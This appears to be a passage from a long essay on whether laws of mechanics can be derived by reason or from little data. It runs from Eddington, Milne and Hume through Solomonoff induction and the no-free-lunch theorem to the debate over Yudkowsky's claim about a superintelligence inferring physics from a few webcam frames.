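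Eddington started from Paul Dirac's 1928 equation for the electron, which uses four-by-four tables of numbers. Each table has 16 independent components. To describe two electrons, he paired each component of one with each component of the other and arranged the pairs in a 16-by-16 table. Because electrons are indistinguishable, he required the table to stay the same when the two swap places. The 120 entries below the diagonal then repeat the 120 above it, which leaves 136 independent entries, including the 16 on the diagonal. In 1929 he identified this number with 1/α.

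The measured value was closer to 137. Eddington soon raised his result to 137, and critics called him Sir Arthur Adding-One. He argued that the possibility of exchanging the two particles contributes one more degree of freedom.

The modern value of 1/α is 137.036. It differs from 137 by only about one part in 3,800, but that difference is more than a million times the uncertainty of the best measurements. Physicists have also found that the electric force becomes stronger at very short distances, so that 1/α falls to about 128 in high-energy collisions, and counting table entries does not explain this change.

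Eddington's argument would be weak evidence even if the value had turned out to be exactly 137. He had accepted 136 as the result of pure reasoning until measurements counted against it, and then found a reason for 137. The counting is correct, but he never gave a convincing reason why the number of entries in a table should equal the strength of a force. In 1931 the physicists Guido Beck, Hans Bethe and Wolfgang Riezler parodied the method in a German journal. They "derived" the temperature of absolute zero, −273 degrees, as −(2 × 137 − 1), although the figure depends on the Celsius scale.

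In *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939), Eddington defended his position with a story about a man who studies sea life using a net with two-inch holes. The man concludes that no sea creature is shorter than two inches. He could have reached this law by examining the net, without catching anything. Eddington thought that the fundamental laws of physics similarly reflect how physicists observe and think.

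Eddington's story of the fishing net explains how some apparent laws could come from the observer. But we cannot learn from the net how many fish it will catch, or whether most of them will be three inches long or thirty. A constant such as α is more like those facts than like the absence of small fish from the catch, unless someone can show how our methods of measurement would produce the same value in any world. Eddington's account of what the observer contributes also depended on Dirac's equation and four-dimensional spacetime, both of which physicists had arrived at with the help of experiments.

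### Milne, Dirac and the quarrel of 1937

The Oxford mathematician Edward Milne attempted a similar deduction for the universe as a whole. In *Relativity, Gravitation and World-Structure* (1935) he started from observers who have clocks and exchange light signals. He added what he called the cosmological principle, that the universe looks the same to all of them, and tried to derive the laws of motion and gravitation as theorems.

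In Milne's account of the expanding universe, particles leave one place at time zero, all moving slower than light. After a time t, a particle with speed v has travelled a distance r = vt, so at any moment the more distant particles are moving away proportionally faster. Edwin Hubble had reported this pattern for galaxies in 1929. Milne obtained it without any theory of gravity, and he could choose the number of particles at each speed so that an observer on any of them would see the same picture.

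The derivation assumes a common starting point and constant speeds, so it doesn't establish that the universe is like this. If gravity slows the galaxies, or if Λ speeds them up, the universe can still look the same to every observer, but v is no longer r/t. Milne also derived an inverse-square attraction whose strength G grows in proportion to the age of the universe.

Dirac reached the opposite conclusion in February 1937. The electric attraction between a proton and an electron is about 2 × 10³⁹ times their gravitational attraction. The age of the universe is roughly the same number when measured in units of the time light takes to cross an electron. Dirac supposed that the two numbers are connected and always remain proportional. Gravity must then weaken as the universe ages, with G falling in inverse proportion to its age.

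In May 1937 the physicist Herbert Dingle attacked all three men in "Modern Aristotelianism", an article in the journal *Nature*. He accused them of replacing observation with general principles, as Galileo's opponents had done. *Nature* published replies in June. Milne defended his method by comparing it to geometry, in which one deduces theorems from axioms and then checks whether the world fits them. Dirac answered that science needs a balance between building up from observations and deducing consequences from speculative assumptions.

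Dirac's reply is a good defence of inventing hypotheses, and without that defence Dingle's charge would also apply to much of Einstein's work. It helps Eddington less, because he held that the results were knowable without any check. Milne's appeal to geometry has the same limit, since geometers can deduce theorems from Euclid's axioms or from axioms that contradict them.

Observation could settle the disagreement about G. If gravity strengthened in proportion to the age of the universe, or weakened in inverse proportion to it, it would now be changing by roughly one part in ten billion a year. Astronomers have since tracked the Moon and planets with lasers, radar and atomic clocks accurately enough to detect a far smaller change, and they have found neither an increase nor a decrease.

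## Induction made formal: what can be learned from no data and from little, 1748–2015

Descartes, d'Alembert and Eddington each tried to prove laws of nature by reasoning, and each attempt failed at a different point. In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume gave a general reason why such proofs fail. Mathematicians later restated the problem using probability, which makes it possible to calculate how much a reasoner can learn from a given amount of data.

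### Hume's billiard balls

Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, distinguished relations of ideas, such as the theorems of geometry, from matters of fact. Unlike a theorem, any matter of fact can be denied without contradiction. For example, the claim that the sun will not rise tomorrow is intelligible.

Hume held that when one billiard ball rolls straight toward another, reason has no ground for preferring one outcome over the others. Both balls might stop, or the first might come straight back or leap off in any direction. He thought people believe they could have predicted the real outcome only because they have seen such things since infancy. Similarly, nobody could tell by reasoning that a released stone will fall rather than rise. He said the same of a law of motion, that a body's force is proportional to its quantity of matter and its velocity.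 Geometry helps people apply this law to machines, but "all the abstract reasonings in the world" would not bring them a step closer to discovering it.

Reasoning can do more with collisions than Hume allowed. Huygens derived a single outcome for two colliding elastic balls from the principle of relativity and a few other assumptions. But one can also deny each of those assumptions without contradiction, so Hume's argument applies to them rather than to the outcome.

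Hume then asked why past observations should tell us anything about the future. Logic can't guarantee that they do, since it is conceivable that something just like snow will fall tomorrow and burn like fire. Experience can't guarantee it either, since the argument that nature will stay uniform because it always has been already assumes that the past is a guide to the future. Hume concluded that people rely on habit. On his view, Newton's generalization from the planets and moons to all bodies has no proof.

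The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* points out a possible way around the first half of the argument. If we can conceive of a stone rising, nobody can prove a priori that it will fall, but someone might still prove a priori that it very probably will.

### Goodman's emeralds

Even a reasoner who was sure that nature is uniform would need to know which patterns continue. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955, fourth edition 1983), invented the word "grue" to show this. An emerald is grue if someone examines it before time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined before t is therefore both green and grue. An emerald not examined before t will be green if the green pattern continues and blue if the grue pattern does.

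Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed as an artificial word with a date hidden in it, because which words contain a date depends on the language one starts with. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which applies to things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise, would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. "Regularities are where you find them," Goodman wrote, "and you can find them anywhere." He thought some patterns are fit to extend because of how people have described the world in the past.

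The planets provide a similar example without a date. If r is a planet's distance from the Sun in units of the Earth's distance, its period in years is very nearly r to the power 3/2. Now add to this formula a millionth of

(r − 0.388)(r − 0.724)(r − 1)(r − 1.524)(r − 5.197)(r − 9.510).

The numbers are the distances of the six planets that Newton knew, so the extra term is zero for all six and the new formula fits his data exactly as well as Kepler's. For Uranus, at a distance of 19.2, Kepler's formula gives a period of 84 years and the new one gives 99. The true period is 84 years, but until Herschel found Uranus, astronomers knew of no planet for which the two formulas differed. Replacing the millionth with other numbers gives infinitely many more formulas that fit.

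### Bayes's rule without data

Most people would reject the longer formula at once as improbable. Bayes's rule, which the English clergyman Thomas Bayes worked out in an essay published after his death, shows where such judgements enter. Let P(H) be the prior, the probability of a hypothesis H before any data arrive. After someone observes evidence E, the probability becomes

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E),

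where P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true, and P(E) is its probability averaged over all the hypotheses.

If there are no data, E is certain under every hypothesis, so P(E | H) and P(E) both equal 1 and the final probability equals the prior. A reasoner can still discover that a hypothesis contradicts itself and reduce its probability to zero. But the consistent hypotheses, which include all of Laplace's rival laws of motion, keep the probabilities they started with.

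Laplace tried to supply the prior by reason too, using the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favor any of them. If an urn holds white and black balls in an unknown proportion, and all proportions are equally probable at the start, then after w white balls in N draws the next ball is white with probability (w + 1)/(N + 2). After 90 white balls in 100 draws, this probability is 0.89. With no draws it is 1/2, which only restates the prior.

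The principle of indifference gives conflicting answers when the possibilities can be divided up in several ways. Suppose an attraction falls off with distance r as 1/r^p, where p is between 1 and 3. If all values of p are equally probable, the probability that p is less than 2 is 1/2. But one can also describe the law by the fraction of the force that remains at twice the distance, which lies between 1/8 and 1/2. That fraction is more than 1/4 exactly when p is less than 2, so if all values of the fraction are equally probable, the probability that p is less than 2 is 2/3. Both priors also give zero probability to p being exactly 2, and by Bayes's rule no amount of data can then raise it.

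### Solomonoff's prediction method

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that favours simple hypotheses. In Solomonoff induction, the data are a string of binary digits, or bits, and each hypothesis is a computer program that prints such a string.

1. Give every program of length K bits the weight 2⁻ᴷ. This is the chance of writing the program by accident, by tossing a coin for each digit. Each extra bit halves the weight. In a language where no complete program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1.
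2. Delete every program whose output disagrees with the data so far.
3. Compare the total weight of the remaining programs that print 0 next with that of the programs that print 1, and predict the digit with the greater total.

No computer can carry this out in full, because some programs run for a very long time without printing the next digit and there is no general way to tell whether they ever will. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) nevertheless defend the method in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* as a formal account of induction that deals with many problems that trouble other accounts.

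If the data come from a program K bits long, the method makes at most K wrong predictions. Whenever a prediction is wrong, the programs behind it held at least half of the remaining weight, and step 2 deletes them. After m mistakes, the remaining weight is therefore at most 2⁻ᵐ. But the true program is never wrong, so its own weight of 2⁻ᴷ always remains, and m cannot be greater than K. Solomonoff published a similar theorem in 1978 for data that contain an element of chance. The expected total squared difference between the predicted and the true probabilities is at most about 0.35K, apart from a constant.

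The number of mistakes stays below K however long the string goes on, but the bound doesn't determine when they occur. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that if the shortest program is longer than m bits, the method could get all of its first m predictions wrong. The bound also assumes that some program produces the data, and it covers only the prediction of further data of the same kind. From a record of stones dropped in one room, the method would learn to predict falls in that room, but a program for constant acceleration would do this as well as one for universal gravitation.

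### A law 500 bits long

Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for Newton's laws in some language takes 500 bits, about as much as 60 typed characters. The program's weight before any data is then 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹.

The simplest rival hypothesis is that every digit of the data is a coin toss. Its program is so short that one can ignore its length. Under this hypothesis, each digit had a probability of 1/2, so each digit that Newton's laws predict correctly doubles the odds in their favour.

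| Bits of data predicted correctly | Odds of the 500-bit law against coin tosses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ |
| 250 | 1 to 2 × 10⁷⁵ |
| 500 | Even |
| 520 | About a million to 1 |

This can take few observations. A direction around the sky, recorded to the nearest arcminute, is one of 21,600 possibilities and so carries 14.4 bits, which means 35 such records supply just over 500 bits. But the program must print the records, so it must also include the masses, starting positions and starting velocities of the Sun and planets. At six decimal digits each, or 20 bits, those 63 numbers take 1,260 bits, more than twice as many as the laws. The program must also include a bridge rule, the part of the hypothesis that specifies how the state of the world produces the data a given observer receives.

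Coin tosses are also a weak rival. A theory accurate to one arcminute gains a factor of only about five, or 2.3 bits, with each record against an older method of calculating planetary positions with errors of about five arcminutes. If the older method's program were 50 bits shorter, the more accurate theory would need about 22 records to make up the difference.

Simplicity gives little reason to prefer an inverse-square law to an inverse-cube law, or the reverse. The two programs differ in one small number, so their lengths differ by about one bit and their weights by a factor of about two. A single observation separates them far more sharply, as Newton's comparison of the Moon with a falling stone did. Simplicity is more useful against Hall's exponent of 2.00000016, because its eight extra decimal digits could take up to 27 bits and so reduce its weight by a factor of up to 100 million.

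In other cases simplicity favours the wrong law. Under the older law F = kv, the positions of the bodies determine their velocities, so a program for the Sun and eight planets doesn't need 27 of the 63 numbers. That saves 540 bits, more than the whole assumed length of Newton's laws. Before any observation, a world that obeys F = kv would therefore be about 2⁵⁴⁰ times more probable under this prior than a Newtonian one. An endless row of zeros, which takes only a few bits to program, would be more probable than either, so a reasoner who relied on simplicity and had no data would expect a world much simpler than ours.

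### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language with a one-character instruction for Newton's laws, which would give those laws a large weight before any data came in. Someone else could do the same for an inverse-cube law. This is Goodman's problem again, since "grue" takes fewer symbols than "green" in a language that has "grue" as a basic word.

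The standard reply is the invariance theorem. Putting a translator in front of any program written in language A lets it run in language B. If the translator is c bits long, no hypothesis needs more than c extra bits in B, so the bound on mistakes rises by at most c. With millions of bits of data, a translator of a few hundred bits hardly matters. But the theorem puts no limit on c, and without data to offset it, a c of 500 bits is enough to move Newton's laws from nearly certain to nearly impossible.

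It would help if one language were the natural choice. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find it. He supposed that computers keep simulating one another, with shorter translators more likely, and looked for the long-run share of time each computer would get, but no such stable shares exist. Another option is to require a language with short translators to and from some standard computer, but that still requires choosing the standard.

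The choice of language can do permanent damage to a reasoner that acts as well as predicts. Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a prior like Solomonoff's to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. For any fixed course of behaviour, they built a prior that gives a high probability to a world that produces the same observations as the ordinary one while the agent keeps to the course, but gives zero reward for ever once it departs. The agent never gets evidence against this world while it stays on the course, and it departs only if it expects almost no reward from staying.

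This result doesn't affect a reasoner that only predicts, because the bound on its mistakes still holds. But physics also needed experiments, such as Cavendish's measurement of the gravitational constant G. An agent whose prior led it to expect disaster from touching his apparatus could watch the planets forever without learning G.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The American researcher David Wolpert (1996) showed in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that, in one sense, no method of learning from data is better than any other unless we assume something about the world. If we compare any two methods only by their errors on cases that the data did not include, then, loosely speaking, each does better than the other for equally many possible truths.

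Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with someone who predicts on each of three mornings whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N). There are eight possible histories. The table compares two rules that both predict T on the first day. After that, the first rule predicts the same as the day before and the second predicts the opposite.

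| History | Mistakes, expecting the same | Mistakes, expecting the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

Each of the 128 possible rules, including one that ignores the past, gets half of its 24 predictions wrong. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in each of three histories, two mistakes in each of another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one.

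Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies the theorem to physics. The cases are all the ways to set up an experiment, and the truth to be learned is the laws that determine the results. If one scientist draws better theories from data than another in some universes, the other does better in the rest, even if all these universes have produced identical data so far.

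The equality depends on treating all possible truths as equally likely. After two tasty breakfasts, the histories TTT and TTN remain. If they were equally likely at the start, they still are, so the learner can infer nothing about the third day from the first two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote the computer scientist Bharat Rao and his colleagues, who described this premise in 1995 as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". On this view, it is hardly surprising that all methods do equally badly there.

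The same premise explains how the no-free-lunch theorem can be true alongside Solomonoff's bound. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 binary digits, but fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ programs shorter than 900 bits. If all the strings are equally likely, as the theorem assumes, the chance that the data come from such a program is less than one in 2¹⁰⁰. Solomonoff's method does well on strings with short programs, which are extremely rare under that assumption.

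Our world doesn't look like a random draw from all possible ones. Kepler's rule held for Uranus and Neptune, which neither Kepler nor Newton knew about. But this is an observation, and concluding from it that the next planet will also obey the rule is the circular reasoning Hume described.

Wolpert writes that he never meant to recommend the uniform distribution. He argues that anyone who prefers a method needs a reason to think that it in particular suits the world, and that it isn't enough to know that the world is not uniform. He adds that for every prior under which one method does better than another, there is a prior under which it does worse. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that treating all priors alike repeats the uniform assumption at a higher level, and that Wolpert must justify it as much as his critics must justify their own assumptions.

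They are right about that, but they also prove a weaker theorem that doesn't need the assumption. For any method that draws conclusions from data alone, there is some situation where it does badly and another method does well. This is enough to rule out a method that works in every world, however intelligent its designer.

### What a prior could rest on

These results rule out certainty about Newton's laws without data, but they don't imply that learning must be slow. Suppose a reasoner knows that the law of attraction is one of a thousand equally probable candidates, each of which gives a definite answer to every yes-or-no question about the data. By the same halving argument as before, the reasoner makes at most nine wrong predictions, because 2¹⁰ is more than 1,000. Ignatowski's derivation narrowed the possibilities further, to a single unknown constant. However, the right law may not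 be on the list. Laplace would have accepted only priors that assumed time is the same for all observers, so no amount of data could have led him to Einstein's theory unless he changed that assumption.

A well-chosen prior could therefore replace much observation, if a reasoner had grounds for choosing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have largely given up looking for an a priori argument that singles out one prior. Many hold that any consistent set of starting probabilities is reasonable and that Bayes's rule only determines how to revise them. Colin Howson compares this to logic, which shows what follows from given premises but does not supply them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend machine learning in a similar way. A standard method takes data and a chosen set of hypotheses, and it provably does about as well as that set allows.

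Some philosophers still defend a direct appeal to reason. John Foster argues that a law limited to a particular period is more mysterious than one that holds at all times, so it explains the observations less well. If he is right, a reasoner could dismiss grue emeralds and gravity that changes next year without evidence. But an inverse-cube law that holds at all times is no more mysterious than an inverse-square one, so this argument would leave the reasoner with many laws to choose from.

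In practice, scientists take their priors from experience. They expect forces to vary with small whole-number powers of distance because such laws have worked before. This can't answer Hume, since the first prior would still need a justification. It also means that a physicist who recognises the right law after three measurements has used more data than those three, because earlier observations made that law a likely candidate.

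## The dispute since 2008 over how much experience a strong reasoner needs

Since 2008, writers on artificial intelligence have argued about how little data a mind much more intelligent than any human would need to establish Newton's laws. Few of them believe that any reasoner could do so with no data. Much of the argument concerns one example, an apple falling in front of a webcam.

### The third frame of a falling apple

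The example comes from Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), most of which is a short story. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star about every second. The changes form a message of 4,194,304 bits, which arrives over a month and a half and fills a grid of 512 by 256 cells. Another grid follows every ten years.

After years of work on the first grid, two explanations remain. The grid may be a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change according to simple rules. The first 128 bits of the second grid rule out the known automata. Physicists then write equations for the moving objects, but they have to make major changes after the third grid, which contains the first information about accelerations. The fifth grid looks almost exactly as they expected.

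Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would invent general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. He does not claim that three frames would establish the theory, which would be under direct consideration but "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". He adds that one frame might be enough to suggest the theory if it showed how a blade of grass bends.

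He argues that the laws of physics are fairly simple and that Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein had a use for it. This is a good reason to think that a strong reasoner could invent general relativity. But the reasoner could do that without seeing any frames, so the harder question is whether the frames would make the theory more probable.

Yudkowsky agrees with the objection that a reasoner can learn only a finite amount from finite data, but he thinks this limit is far above anything scientists have achieved. He accepts that one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version. He also accepts that a bit provides no information about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across the worlds the reasoner considers probable. Reaching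 the limit would take infinite computing power, enough to carry out Solomonoff induction, and he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no mind will come close.

He is right that the raw number of bits is not the obstacle. An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains 7.4 million bits, far more than any estimate of the length of Newton's laws. But only the bits correlated with those laws can help a reasoner infer them.

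### What each frame can test

Three webcam frames of a falling apple cannot show whether its acceleration is constant. Let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be the distances in pixels that the apple has fallen by each of the first three frames. A parabola or a straight line passes through any three such positions, and the acceleration that fits them is y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁ pixels per frame per frame. An apple lowered by hand would also give three positions and an acceleration.

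If it is constant, the fourth position must be

y₄ = 3y₃ − 3y₂ + y₁.

The fourth frame is the first that can contradict this. The table compares an apple dropped from rest with an imaginary one that moves three times as far in each interval as in the one before. Distances are in units of 5.4 millimetres, which is how far the dropped apple falls in the first thirtieth of a second.

| Frame | Constant acceleration | Each step three times the last |
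|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 | 16 | 40 |

In the fourth frame the two apples are about 22 millimetres apart, or about ten pixels if the picture is 480 pixels high and shows one metre. That gap is easy to see. But rounding each of the first three positions to the nearest pixel can shift the predicted fourth position by up to three and a half pixels, so smaller departures from constant acceleration would take more frames to detect.

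More frames of the same apple would not reveal the inverse-square law. Under that law, the apple's acceleration increases slightly as it gets closer to the Earth's centre. In a one-metre fall, the apple travels about 50 nanometres farther than it would under constant acceleration. One pixel covers about 2 millimetres, which is 40,000 times as much. An inverse-cube law would add about 80 nanometres instead of 50, and general relativity differs from Newton's theory by even less. In Yudkowsky's terms, the apple's positions are almost uncorrelated with the choice between these laws.

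### titotal's objections

In April 2023, a computational physicist writing as titotal published a long criticism of Yudkowsky's passage. He takes it to mean that three frames would make Newton's theory highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. The first reading is reasonable, since Yudkowsky suggests that Newtonian mechanics might be the dominant hypothesis. The second is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote.

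titotal accepts that the first few images would teach a reasoner a great deal. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, marks near its middle would move farther across the picture than marks near its edge, and some would disappear on one side while others appeared on the other. A reasoner could guess from this that the red patch is a solid object in three dimensions. But he expects the gains to shrink quickly, because the twenty-first frame of a steady fall adds little to the first twenty.

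He then argues that a video of two falling apples would count against universal gravitation. Both apples accelerate downward at the same rate, and neither visibly moves toward the other. As an example he takes two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart. The attraction between them is

F = Gm₁m₂/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1)/0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing the force by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. titotal gives 2 × 10⁻¹², which is more than ten times too small, apparently because he did not divide by the mass. In empty space the apples would collide after about 1.2 days, rather than the five days he gives, and each would move 1.3 nanometres in the first ten seconds, rather than a tenth of a nanometre.

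The correction does not affect his conclusion, because 1.3 nanometres is still more than a million times smaller than a pixel. He estimates that a gentle breeze pushes an apple with about 0.02 newtons, or seven billion times the attraction between the apples. Averaging over many videos might not remove the effect of the air, since two apples side by side could change the airflow in a way that always draws them together.

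The downward acceleration also has many possible explanations. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might push or pull on everything equally, or objects might simply accelerate when nothing holds them up. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, a reasoner has to suppose an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times farther away than anything the camera shows. titotal thinks simplicity counts heavily against this last explanation.

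That may be unfair to a strong reasoner, which would expect the world to continue beyond the edges of the picture and could easily imagine a planet. But the planet would still be one explanation among several, and nothing in the video favours it. Grass does not help much, because how a blade bends depends on its weight, stiffness and internal structure, none of which the camera measures.

At the end of his post, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and of grass are computer renderings. The programs that made them did not include Newtonian gravity or general relativity, so nobody could correctly deduce from the pictures that either law governed what they show. A reasoner that receives a few images can't rule out that they were made the same way.

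Some readers replied that a real apple provides evidence beyond its motion. In a world with only Newton's mechanics and the classical theory of electricity, electrons would spiral into nuclei in a tiny fraction of a second, so apples could not exist. Even a rendered apple needs a maker who lives in a world whose laws allow life. This is a fair point about Yudkowsky's theoretical limit. To use the evidence, however, a reasoner would have to calculate which candidate laws lead to apples or to people, and Yudkowsky assumed infinite computing power for this kind of calculation.

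### Whether a few minutes of video would be enough

One contributor to LessWrong, the forum that now hosts Yudkowsky's essay, has made a stronger claim, though he allows more frames. He holds that almost any video a few minutes long would be enough to derive Newtonian physics, and probably relativity and quantum physics too. He argues that scientists needed their experiments mainly to convince one another.

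The claim is most plausible for the laws of motion. If the video shows balls rolling into each other on a smooth table, a reasoner can compare their changes in velocity and find that the ratio is constant for each pair. With three balls, it can check that the ratios agree, the test Mach said only experience could provide. Cloth, springs and swinging lamps would provide further tests.

Gravitation is harder to infer, even if the sky is visible. In a webcam image 60 degrees wide and 640 pixels across, each pixel covers more than five arcminutes. In ten minutes, the Moon moves about that far against the stars, and Mars moves less than half an arcminute. Such a video would not show Kepler's relation between periods and distances, which Newton used to calculate the force.

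The contributor also suggested that any picture of the night sky shows gravity bending light, and that people before Einstein had lacked only a good explanation for it. But nobody had observed the effect before the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers looked for it because general relativity predicted it. Starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, or about a two-hundredth of a pixel in this webcam's images.

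### Simplicity and bridge rules

The main argument that a reasoner could learn so much from a video is that the true laws are short. The same contributor estimated that a program for general relativity would need fewer than 10,000 bits and expected that hardly any other program of that length would fit the video. A program that listed the pixels would fit perfectly but be far longer. The argument works only if the video rules out nearly all other short programs, but a program for constant downward acceleration would be much shorter than one for general relativity and would predict the apple's fall equally well.

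Other defenders of Yudkowsky questioned whether Newton's theory is simpler than Einstein's. Einstein's equation takes only a few symbols, and Newton's seems simpler partly because people take flat space and universal time for granted and do not count the symbols needed to describe them. But Einstein's symbols stand for long expressions in the metric and its derivatives. The comparison depends on the language used to write the programs, and the fall of an apple cannot settle it because both theories predict the same positions.

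These defenders also distinguished a law's simplicity from how easy it is to calculate with. A programmer simulating an apple in a room would choose constant acceleration because it runs fastest, but that is not evidence about the actual world's laws. This is correct, but titotal has a reason to mention speed, because a reasoner has to consider what a simulation's builders would have bothered to include if the images might come from one.

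A more serious difficulty concerns bridge rules. A law of gravity alone does not predict any pixels. The complete hypothesis must also specify a planet with apples on it, sunlight reflecting off one of them, a lens that focuses the light on a sensor, and electronics that turn the sensor's output into a string of digits in a certain order. Solomonoff's method penalizes every bit of this description at the same rate as the bits of the laws. One critic therefore expected the method to prefer more complicated laws with simpler bridge rules. For example, a hypothesis in which the world is only a grid of coloured cells would hardly need a bridge rule.

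A defender answered that the bridge rules might take about a megabyte and that a few images already provide a couple of megabytes. Nobody has measured the length of the bridge rules, but even by this estimate three frames provide too little data. At a megabyte, the bridge rules alone would take up 8 million bits of a physical explanation. A shorter program could list every pixel of the first frame in 7.4 million bits and, with a short addition that moves the red patch down the picture, print a rough version of the next two.

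A longer and more varied video could reverse this. The program has to state the bridge rules only once, while a description without physics needs new patches and rules whenever something new happens. The defenders' claim is therefore more plausible for an hour of ordinary life than for three frames of an apple. Even then, the method would choose whatever laws predict that hour with the shortest program, and these need not include an inverse-square attraction that can't be detected in the pixels.

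### Kelly's "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, attacked the idea that intelligence alone can solve scientific problems, which he called "thinkism", in a late 2008 post of the same name on his blog, The Technium. He was responding to the prediction that progress would become almost instantaneous once machines were smarter than people. He argued that no amount of thought will show how cells age, because this takes experiments on living things, and cell metabolism limits how fast those experiments can go. He also wrote that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

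The history of mechanics supports Kelly on measurement. Nobody could have worked out the strength of gravity by reasoning alone, and Cavendish had to wait several minutes for each swing of his balance. But "nothing new" is too strong. Clairaut corrected his account of the Moon without a new instrument, and Laplace found a cycle of about 880 years in the motions of Jupiter and Saturn using data that others already had.

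Kelly quoted with disbelief a scenario in which a machine works out within hours how proteins fold. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratories could measure them. It had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over several decades. The program did far more with the existing data than Kelly's argument suggests, but it could not have worked without that data.

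*Think Twice* (2013), a detailed reply to Kelly, argues that people often fail to use what they already have. Craftsmen made lenses at least 2,700 years ago, but microscopes good enough to show cells appeared only in the seventeenth century. The reply also argues that a more intelligent mind needs less information to reach a conclusion. As evidence, it cites a study in which half the participants recognised a six-by-seven-pixel portrait of Napoleon containing about 168 bits.

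The portrait is weak evidence for learning from little data, because nobody could have learned from it what Napoleon looked like. The participants had seen thousands of faces and many pictures of Napoleon, so the 168 bits only had to pick him out from the people they already knew. Ten bits are enough to choose among a thousand people.

*Think Twice* is more convincing about the speed of experiments. It accepts that experiments are necessary but notes that a machine could run many at once, choose them better and make them smaller. The machine could drop a diamond grain in a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Tower of Pisa. A weight takes about 3.4 seconds to fall from the tower, while a grain falls a hundredth of a millimetre in 1.4 milliseconds, so the machine could repeat the experiment thousands of times in the time one weight takes to fall.

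Making an experiment smaller does not always make it easier. If Cavendish had made his balls and the distances between them ten times smaller, each mass would have been a thousandth as large, and the attraction would have fallen to a ten-thousandth. Physicists in Vienna measured the attraction between gold balls two millimetres across in 2021, but they needed far more delicate equipment than Cavendish's. Planets can't be made smaller or faster, so someone without older records would have to wait 29 years to see Saturn orbit the Sun once.

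In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton gave a newer version of Kelly's case. Silver led the development of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Sutton helped found the study of learning from rewards. They argued that a program that learns mainly from human writing inherits the assumptions of its time. One trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago might have used Newtonian mechanics. To get beyond either stage, a program would have had to make hypotheses and test them in the real world.

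Silver and Sutton use "experience" to mean more than observation. One of their examples, the program AlphaProof, began with about 100,000 formal mathematical proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. The checker's corrections contained no information about the physical world. This kind of experience could make a program much better at deriving the consequences of Newton's laws, but the program would never learn from it whether gravity falls off as the square or the cube of the distance.

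### Balls leaving curved tubes

People have far more visual experience than Yudkowsky's imaginary machine. By age twenty, a person has been awake for more than 100,000 hours, equivalent to over ten billion webcam frames, and has handled objects as well as watched them.

In 1980 the psychologists Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green tested what this experience had taught university students. They gave the students drawings of curved tubes lying flat, seen from above, and asked them to draw the path of a ball after it shot out of the end. The ball should continue straight in the direction it was moving when it left. For a spiral tube, about half of the students drew a path that kept curving. Many seemed to think the tube gave the ball a tendency to curve, which gradually wore off.

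Another common error resembles the older law F = kv. In 1982 John Clement asked engineering students to draw the forces on a tossed coin as it rose. Apart from air resistance, the only force is gravity, which points down. Nearly nine in ten students gave a wrong answer before taking a mechanics course, typically adding an upward force to keep the coin moving. Roughly three-quarters of those he tested after a course also got it wrong.

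People's answers about motion depend on how psychologists ask the question. Mary Kaiser, Dennis Proffitt and Kenneth Anderson found in 1985 that people who draw curved paths mostly pick the straight one as natural when they see the alternatives in motion. In another study, Kaiser and other colleagues found that people did much better when asked about water coming out of a curved hose than about a ball coming out of a curved tube. People had therefore learned how some familiar things move without arriving at a law that covers all of them.

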